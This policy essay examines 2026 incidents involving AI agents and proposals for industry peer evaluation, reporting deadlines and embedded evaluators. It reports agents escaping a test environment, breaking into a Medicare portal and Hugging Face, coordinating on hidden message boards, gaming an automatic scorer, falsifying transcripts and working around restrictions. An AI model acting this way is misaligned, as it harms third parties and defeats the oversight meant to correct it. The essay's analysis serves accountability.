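In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the agent's actions from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

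Nobody noticed the portal breach when it happened. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered it on 11 August. The company was then reviewing billions of past agent runs because of the Hugging Face intrusion, and without that intrusion the portal breach might never have come to light.

OpenAI waited another 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and then emailed an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the email almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

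The delay lasted 83 days. For the first 54, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, which is a failure of monitoring. The last 29 are a better test of candour. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts". Although checking takes time and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time, OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning in August and corrected it later.

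OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports Kwon as saying that staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical people to contact. That is plausible and would explain the choice of inbox. It also suggests that the staff involved did not think their senior managers should handle a break-in at a government agency. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. Nothing published shows whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

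The Australian government has also withheld the findings of a rapid review it commissioned, though it accepted all 18 recommendations. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Marles said the unpublished report showed that the country has "really good cybersecurity protections". The public cannot check this claim, and an agent had got into a government portal without the agency noticing. In September, Marles had also described the agent's dealings with three other government sites as apparently "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the documents tabled in November describe the failed attempt to get non-public data from one of those sites.

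### Warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had much more warning of what happened at Hugging Face. In July, while OpenAI was testing what its models could do in a cyberattack, agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that an internal team had seen early signs in late May. An agent was using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and some agents were reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

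Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the affected system, which also wiped the agents' message board. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

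INPO made a similar mistake at Davis-Besse, where its evaluators saw many of the plant's weaknesses but did not consider them together. Different people at OpenAI held different parts of the evidence. A reviewer who interviewed both teams in the first week of July might have connected those parts, but only if someone at OpenAI had thought the May observations worth mentioning.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running during these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may overstate what the software could have done at the time, because OpenAI has since improved it using what it learned about this kind of behaviour from the investigation.

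Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) says OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face already had.

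On 21 July, OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, a day after making the connection. It later took about 30 times as long to report the Australian portal incident. One good reason for the difference is that the Hugging Face attack was far more serious. But Hugging Face also knew that somebody had broken in and was looking for the culprit, while Services Australia did not know that anything had happened. Two cases cannot prove much, but the contrast is consistent with companies reporting more readily when they are more likely to be found out.

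In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report within weeks, and it published one on 26 August. OpenAI disclosed that agents had broken into its own systems and read 956 stored secrets, a breach that outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering. It also admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting faults in their environment. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's own report was more technical.

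An independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, has since found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site on 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13 May event, while researchers think the probing went beyond what the company's August report described. The researchers found no evidence that this earlier attempt succeeded. Other researchers found roughly 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents on an obscure German wiki, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

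OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had made them public. It may not have known about all of them beforehand, but Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that in some cases OpenAI initially chose not to disclose what it knew.

### What OpenAI let outside investigators see

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

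OpenAI first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, and that account spread widely. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. A developer that believed the first account might just hide its answers better and leave the more worrying problem unaddressed.

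Under the terms of the visit, Wijk and colleagues looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's own investigation. They could not run the internal model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

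The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how agents gained control of part of the company's infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues still consider the exercise an excellent precedent, and no developer was required to offer as much. But it depended entirely on OpenAI's consent, and a company could offer much narrower terms next time.

METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. A peer evaluation body could write those terms into its membership agreement so that nobody has to negotiate them during a crisis.

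### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own in the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 9 October, Anthropic also reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

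In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. It still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which must have made some of its testing harder.

Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting Claude's tip "unacceptable". The criticism is fair, because a convincing false tip could send detectives after an innocent person. But Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the tip, which was in a spam folder, when it could have kept quiet with almost no risk of embarrassment. Anthropic has not published enough to show how much of the two months passed before it noticed the tip and how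 much it spent deciding what to do.

These incidents look more like failures to check than deliberate concealment. Both companies found some of their worst cases by reviewing old records after a scandal, which is more encouraging about their honesty than about their monitoring.

### What a reviewer learns only from the developer

All three incidents left traces on somebody else's computers. Much of what a peer evaluator would want to know leaves none.

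**Unreleased models.** OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026), Axios reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others say training should stop. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A reviewer can't easily tell whether a company's list of models is complete, though the company's computing records might help. If the listed models account for only half of the company's training compute, the reviewer should ask about the rest.

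A company may also abandon a training run because the model behaves badly. Since no product is released, nobody outside the company expects a safety report. OpenAI discovered that agents in one run had increasingly learned to probe the limits of their environment, and that the training then reinforced this behavior. It published the finding while explaining an attack that the whole industry had heard about. Another developer could see the same pattern, stop the run and tell nobody, and its competitors would have to discover the problem themselves.

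Near misses are similar. If the agents had given up in early July, OpenAI would probably have kept the 27 June alert in its files as a minor security matter. INPO's members must report such events. AI developers have shared some with METR, whose Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much non-public information. This is probably the best evidence so far that rivals will admit faults to a body they trust. But they did so voluntarily, and METR cannot be sure what they left out.

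Published test results can be accurate and still mislead. If a model fails two of ten tests for deception, a report that describes only the eight passes will give readers the wrong impression. A peer evaluation body could require members to register each test before running it, which would at least reveal when results were missing. A developer's staff could still run informal tests first and register only those they expected the model to pass.

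### Deadlines for reporting incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Other governments have already written such duties, with very different terms.

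| | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
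| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the EU has been able to enforce the law behind it since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Australia's plan | Bill due in 2027 | Undecided | Undecided |

A reporting deadline would have helped in Australia. If a 15-day limit had applied from 11 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 26 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 14 August.

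But SB 53 would not have required that report. The law requires reporting of loss of control of a model, or tampering with its weights, only if someone is hurt or killed. It also requires reporting of harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Neither the portal breach nor the police tip was close to meeting these conditions.

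The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Some agents did falsify records of their own actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue, perhaps correctly, that no report was due. New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely, so it probably has much the same gap.

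The EU code is broader. It asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, which seems to cover the Hugging Face incident. But the law behind the code concerns models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI did not plan to release the main model in this case. These rules also direct the report to a public authority, so the owner of the damaged system may still have to wait for the developer to get in touch.

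All the fixed deadlines start when the developer discovers or confirms the incident. They could therefore have shortened OpenAI's 29 days of checking, but not the 54 days before it looked. They may also give companies a reason not to look, because the deadline never starts for a fault they don't find. A regulator could address this by requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep the records. OpenAI now does some of this voluntarily. For the most severe alerts, its staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

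Australia's review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines and explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. It also suggested a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The offence could work against the reporting proposals, because a company that might face prosecution has more to lose from an honest report. Parliament could borrow from aviation, where a pilot who promptly reports an inadvertent violation avoids the fine but is still investigated. Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, though the government has not said how much.

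### Staff who speak up and companies that lie

Employees can reveal what a company would rather keep quiet, as the engineers at Peach Bottom and Kei Sugaoka at Tokyo Electric did. Several people at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board in May, and its security team knew about the Australian breach for a month. Axios could report on the internal models in November because employees described their fears.

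SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a violation of SB 53, or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously inside the company and update them every month on its response. An engineer who builds training software and sees something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

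A security engineer who had told the Australian government about the portal in August might not have been legally protected, because the breach posed no catastrophic risk and OpenAI broke no reporting law by staying silent. Australian police later said they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A wider law could protect anyone, including contractors, who reports in good faith that a developer's system has harmed or broken into someone else's system.

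Whistleblower protection does not depend on the developer's goodwill, but it works only if someone recognises a problem and is brave enough to report it. A whistleblower law would not have changed the judgement of the staff on call on 27 June, who saw the alert and thought the test could continue.

Penalties for false statements are easier to enforce once the facts are known, as happened with FirstEnergy after Davis-Besse. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. In none of the three incidents has a government shown that the developer lied, so this rule would have done little. A company can also avoid making a false statement by saying nothing. The penalty becomes more useful if an evaluator can ask direct questions, such as whether any model has reached the internet without permission in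 the past three months, and a senior executive must sign the answers.

### Access that does not depend on consent

Reviewers could learn the most from standing access to a developer's logs. They would not have to wait for OpenAI to decide that the May observations or the June alert mattered. They would also find records of abandoned runs, unreleased models, and unreported tests. This is one argument for embedding evaluators inside the companies.

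The volume of logs is a serious obstacle. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so evaluators would need AI to do most of the reading, and they would have to check that it did not miss the behaviour they were looking for or classify it as acceptable. Developers will also want to keep the raw reasoning in the logs from rivals, so a peer body would probably have its permanent staff do the searching.

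A developer that grants this access by contract can usually withdraw it, and is most likely to want to when the logs are embarrassing. A body with enough standing could discourage this by announcing that a member had shut it out, but only a government can make the access compulsory. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documents and access to the model. It can fine a company that refuses, or that supplies incorrect or misleading information. California has a narrower power over internal models. Under SB 53, large developers need only send the state, by default every three months, their own summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

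Even an evaluator with complete access could be misled. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command than they actually had. The observed changes were small, and as of 13 July the agents had not found a way to rewrite old records. An evaluator should still compare the transcripts with a separate record that the agents cannot reach, because a developer may not know that the logs it hands over are wrong.

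## The industry bodies proposed for frontier AI

In 2026, several AI executives proposed ways for rivals or outsiders to check frontier models. Elon Musk wants developers to test one another's models, and Demis Hassabis wants an industry-funded body to do the testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outside evaluators to work inside each company. By early December, only Amodei's plan was under way.

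### Musk's plan for rivals to test each other

Musk described his plan in an interview that *The Economist* published on 23 July. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, each developer would give its competitors a week or two with a new model before releasing it. The companies would also hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. The government would step in only if one company reported a problem that another was not fixing. Musk wanted to start immediately.

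Musk thinks officials who do not build frontier models would struggle to judge whether one is fit to release. David Victor gives much the same reason for using peers in nuclear power. But INPO also has permanent staff and written standards, which Musk's plan lacks. Musk's testers would see only the model, so they would learn little about how the company makes decisions.

Disputes would be a problem too. A developer gains when a competitor's launch is delayed, so some complaints would be self-serving. The government would have to decide which ones to believe, but Musk's argument is that officials are bad at making such judgments.

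Rivals might also go easy on each other, as the largest accounting firms seem to have done. Suppose OpenAI has just reviewed a Google model, and another developer, chosen at random, will review OpenAI's next one. The chance that Google is the reviewer is one in two if three developers take part and one in five if six do. Even with six, OpenAI would still expect Google to review one of its models before long.

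In September, Musk backed Amodei's call to slow AI development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, tests that start a week or two before release would reach the most capable models later.

### The Frontier Model Forum

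The industry already has one joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They voluntarily tell each other about vulnerabilities and threats, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that they do not share unreleased models. Musk is asking competitors for much more than the Forum does. His own AI company, xAI, now part of SpaceX, has not joined the Forum.

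The Forum does roughly what INPO's network for circulating event reports does, but a member can ignore a warning, and no one visits to check whether the member has acted on it.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July, while he was still running Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he gave up running Google's AI work in August but remains DeepMind's chair and intends to spend more time on policy.

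The industry had a recent reason to want clear rules. In June, the US commerce secretary put export controls on two of Anthropic's models days after their launch, and Anthropic had to switch them off worldwide for about two weeks. TechCentral reports that Anthropic complained that it had no rules or protocol to follow. A published test before release would be more predictable, though the government could still intervene by other means.

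In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above a threshold would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights. The developer would share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and check whether the model tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests.

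The body would update its tests often, perhaps every three months at first. Developers would help write the early tests. Hassabis wants the body to learn to write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers cannot train their models to pass. He also wants it to encourage good practice inside companies, such as vetting important staff and spending enough on safety research.

Industry would provide most of the money. In his essay, Hassabis promises only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He was more specific in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), where he described a board with an independent majority and hoped for a start before the end of the year.

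Review would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. This matters because the companies paying for the body might be content to keep review voluntary for years.

The compulsory stage would resemble deemed status for American hospitals, so it would need an equivalent of Medicare's validation surveys. Government testers would repeat a sample of the industry body's reviews and publish what the body had missed.

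A bigger weakness is that Hassabis's body would test only models that developers plan to release. It would not have tested the OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Nguyen and colleagues want any agreement with developers to include internal models, which would partly fix this.

They also point out that the body would be an obvious target for spies because it would have access to every developer's next model. They suggest three levels of disclosure. The public would see a rating, the developer would see the detailed findings, and only officials with security clearance would see the most dangerous details of a model's capabilities.

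### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on a version of Hassabis's idea. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that their talks began before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work.

They decided to go ahead without federal oversight after progress stalled on a draft White House order that would have provided it. According to Stan, the Standards Authority would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that the authority would turn the companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks and help developers with their testing.

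The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run the authority. Krishnan had told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", meaning no equivalent of the US drug regulator. The companies also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. By early December, the companies had not announced a chief executive or a launch, or said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

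Certifying auditors may be the most useful of these jobs. The six companies that signed the White House accord have to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence means, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. One company could hire a demanding auditor while another hires a firm that helped design the controls it is checking. Desai runs a company that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them.

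The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) lists 31 January as the deadline for each company to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before those standards are due, and probably before the Standards Authority exists.

| | Musk's mutual testing | Hassabis's standards body | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
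|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Presumably each developer | Mostly industry | Presumably its members |
| Who governs | Nobody, beyond regular calls | A board with an independent majority | Not announced |
| Who tests | Rival developers | The body, with federal help | Undecided |
| What they test | New models | Dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour | Models, against shared standards |
| When | A week or two before release | Up to 30 days before release | Before release |
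| Who sees the results | The rivals | Not specified | Not announced |
| What follows a failure | A complaint to the government | At first nothing binding, later no US release | Not announced |
| Government's role | Last resort | Oversees the body | None planned |

### Amodei's embedded evaluators

In June, Amodei proposed a different plan, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, and compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft.

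In September, Amodei (2026) added a proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies could adopt without waiting for a law. Every frontier developer would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, continuous access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

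By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, outside testing and audits, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower overall pace of development.

These evaluators could see things that a test before release would miss. They would also watch how people at the company make decisions, as INPO's evaluators do at a power station. But they would not be peers, because they come from non-profits rather than other developers.

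Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes station examiners inside large banks. Those examiners are usually public officials with a legal right to see the bank's records. The outside evaluators' access to Anthropic depends on the company's consent unless Congress makes it a legal duty, as Amodei proposed in November. Nolan (2026) nonetheless describes the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

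Even examiners with legal powers can miss serious problems. In 2012, JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London, although American regulators had about a hundred examiners based at the bank. The bank had omitted figures on the unit responsible from some of its reports to them. Evaluators embedded at an AI company could likewise spend months with the wrong team, which is one reason to let them choose where to look.

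Embedded evaluators could also support an industry body. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that companies should set standards together while they wait for laws, and that this will go better if evaluators can verify what each company does. For example, the Standards Authority could write a rule about cutting test environments off from the internet, and the evaluators at each company could check that staff followed it, so that members wouldn't have to take each other's word.

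### Verifiers with a government licence

Fathom, an American non-profit, has spent two years promoting what it calls independent verification organisations. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that the government decide what results a safe system must achieve and license private organisations to check for them. These verifiers would compete for business. A developer that volunteers for verification would get a mark that customers can trust and more certainty about its legal position.

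The model Fathom promotes keeps the company that builds a system separate from whoever tests it and whoever sets the standard. Fathom takes no money from corporations, so AI companies are not paying it to promote the idea. The weak point is competition between verifiers. If developers can choose their verifier, a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one, unless the government checks the verifiers' work and withdraws licences from those that pass bad systems.

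| | Embedded evaluators | Frontier Model Forum | Licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Depends on the evaluator | Its members | Probably the developer |
| Who governs | The evaluator's own managers, on terms agreed with the developer | Its members | Each verifier's managers, under a licence |
| Who tests | Outside organisations such as METR | Nobody | Competing private organisations |
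| What they test | Models, training and company practices | Nothing, though members share warnings | Whether a system meets public standards |
| When | Continuously | As threats appear | When a developer opts in |
| Who sees the results | The developer, and others as the terms allow | Members | Customers and regulators see whether it passed |
| What follows a failure | Mostly bad publicity, unless a law adds penalties | Nothing formal | No trusted mark or legal benefit |
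| Government's role | None required yet | None | Sets standards and licenses verifiers |

None of these proposals fully matches peer evaluation in the nuclear industry. Musk's plan comes closest in its choice of testers, and Amodei's in its access to the company. Hassabis proposes a self-regulatory organisation that tests models, the Standards Authority seems mainly meant to set standards, and Fathom's verifiers are outside auditors. INPO does several of these jobs, so an AI version would have to combine parts of different plans, for example by adding engineers on loan from other developers to an embedded team.

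### The charge that the big developers are forming a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as accepting that AI needs guardrails. He objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these developers, so it also has an interest in the outcome.

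Hassabis's plan partly answers this concern. It exempts models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and any company whose model is good enough can become a frontier lab. But the exemption ends just when a small company becomes a serious competitor. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this point about a plan that OpenAI published in June, comparing the required audits and tests to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier.

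The burden of a review fee depends on its size relative to a company's revenue. A $5 million review would take 0.01% of revenue from a company that brings in $50 billion, but 5% from one that brings in $100 million. An industry body could fix this fairly easily by charging in proportion to revenue, much as INPO bases its dues on how many reactors a member has.

Tests that suit the established companies' methods would be harder to spot. Hassabis wants models to write out their reasoning in words people can read. That is a sensible safety practice, but a newcomer whose model reasons another way could fail on that point even if the model behaved well. Outsiders on the board would help only if they understood the technology well enough to notice such tests.

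The charge is strongest against a coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis says his body could organise if the risks became serious enough. Competitors that agree to hold back their products are doing what a cartel does, even if their motives are good. Amodei accepts that antitrust law makes some coordination difficult and that companies would need government support.

Gomez's complaint also applies more strongly to the Standards Authority than to Hassabis's original plan. If the Standards Authority starts without government oversight, nobody outside it will be able to change its rules the way the Securities and Exchange Commission can change FINRA's.

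### Enforcement and the developers that stay outside

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that a voluntary body would change much. TechCentral quotes him as saying that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". He says the international bodies that set rules on bank capital and money laundering worked because countries and banks that ignored the rules faced real consequences.

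Under Hassabis's proposal, testing would eventually become compulsory, and a model that failed could not be sold in the United States. Until then, he relies partly on prestige, because being a frontier lab would show that a company matters. But a company would earn that prestige by building a powerful model, whether or not the model was safe, so prestige gives developers a reason to take part in testing but very little reason to fix the problems testers find.

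Deadlines can also weaken a compulsory test. Under OpenAI's June plan, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan observes that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. Hassabis does not explain what would happen if the body he proposes needed more than 30 days. It should be able to extend the review when it finds something serious, or developers will gain by submitting problematic models late.

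Some companies may never join. Mark Zuckerberg has refused to coordinate safety standards across the industry, and ETV Bharat reports that Meta thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Meta did sign the White House accord and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so it seems willing to make promises and share warnings but not to accept a common regulator.

A body with three members would lack INPO's complete coverage, but it could still help, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic build many of the most capable models. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI also welcomed Hassabis's plan within a day or so. But praising a framework does not commit a company to joining it, and a careless developer has the most to lose from joining. Large customers and insurers could press such a developer to join by asking for evidence of a review before they signed a contract.

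### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Hassabis would apply his standards to Chinese models too. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that the only incentive he offers Chinese developers to comply is access to the American market. Some of them do little business there. China has also called for a global AI organisation open to every country, which is not what Hassabis proposes.

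Open-weight models are an even harder case, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, thinks security comes from giving many people access to the technology. A developer with that view has little reason to wait 30 days for an American body's permission.

Compulsory review could still have some effect, because Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host a frontier model that had not passed review. This would keep the model out of most large American businesses, but people could still download the weights and run them privately. An industry body can therefore reduce the risk from its members' models, but governments need other defences against models from elsewhere.

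Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist letting a purely American body set international standards. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups from the start. This would probably slow the body down, but foreign regulators are more likely to accept its results if their own people helped design the tests.

### Whether an industry body would replace public law

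A private body might do the most harm by persuading legislators that they no longer need to act. Wheeler warns that a process limited to the companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something". OpenAI's June plan would have Congress override state laws on frontier safety with a single federal system, though Hassabis's essay does not call for repealing any existing laws.

Khan's main worry about that plan is that Congress could cancel state laws with one vote, but the tests, definitions and trained assessors needed to replace them could take years to develop. California's SB 53 already applies, so developers could end up with fewer obligations than they have now. The obvious remedy is to keep state laws in force until the new system works. Amodei seems to agree with much of this. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads him as proposing a minimum standard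 and opposing any broad cancellation of state laws.

Khan also asks whether private assessors are necessary. She thinks the government could test the models itself because there are only about five frontier developers, and that it could perhaps do so faster and more independently than a new private industry. The government would need better access to models, and engineers who could easily earn more elsewhere. If it can get both, the case for a private tester is fairly weak, though a peer body could still be useful for reviewing how companies are run.

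A body that rewrites its tests every three months can keep up with the technology, but each revision gives the best-informed companies another chance to influence the tests. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain their decision. That process would be reasonable for setting the thresholds for who must be tested and what counts as a pass, but it would be too slow for individual test questions, and publishing the questions would spoil them.

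### Paying the people who judge you

Every plan that relies on industry money faces the suspicion that evaluators will go easy on the companies that fund them. Nguyen and colleagues compare the problem to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that gave honest but low ratings risked losing customers to a more lenient one.

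Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $10 million a year and would normally keep it for another five years. If an honest but harsh report creates a 40% chance that the developer hires another evaluator instead, the report costs the evaluator $20 million in expected revenue. The evaluator may report honestly anyway, but its managers will notice the expected loss.

Pooling the fees removes most of the risk that an evaluator will lose work for writing a harsh report. All the developers pay into one fund, and someone other than the developer being evaluated chooses the evaluator.

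A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to commission pollution audits. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others re-measure some of the results. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less.

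The researchers made these changes together and later added bonuses for accuracy, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the pooled fees. Re-measuring a chimney is also much easier than repeating an evaluation of an AI model. Even so, the experiment is better evidence than most of the AI proposals have.

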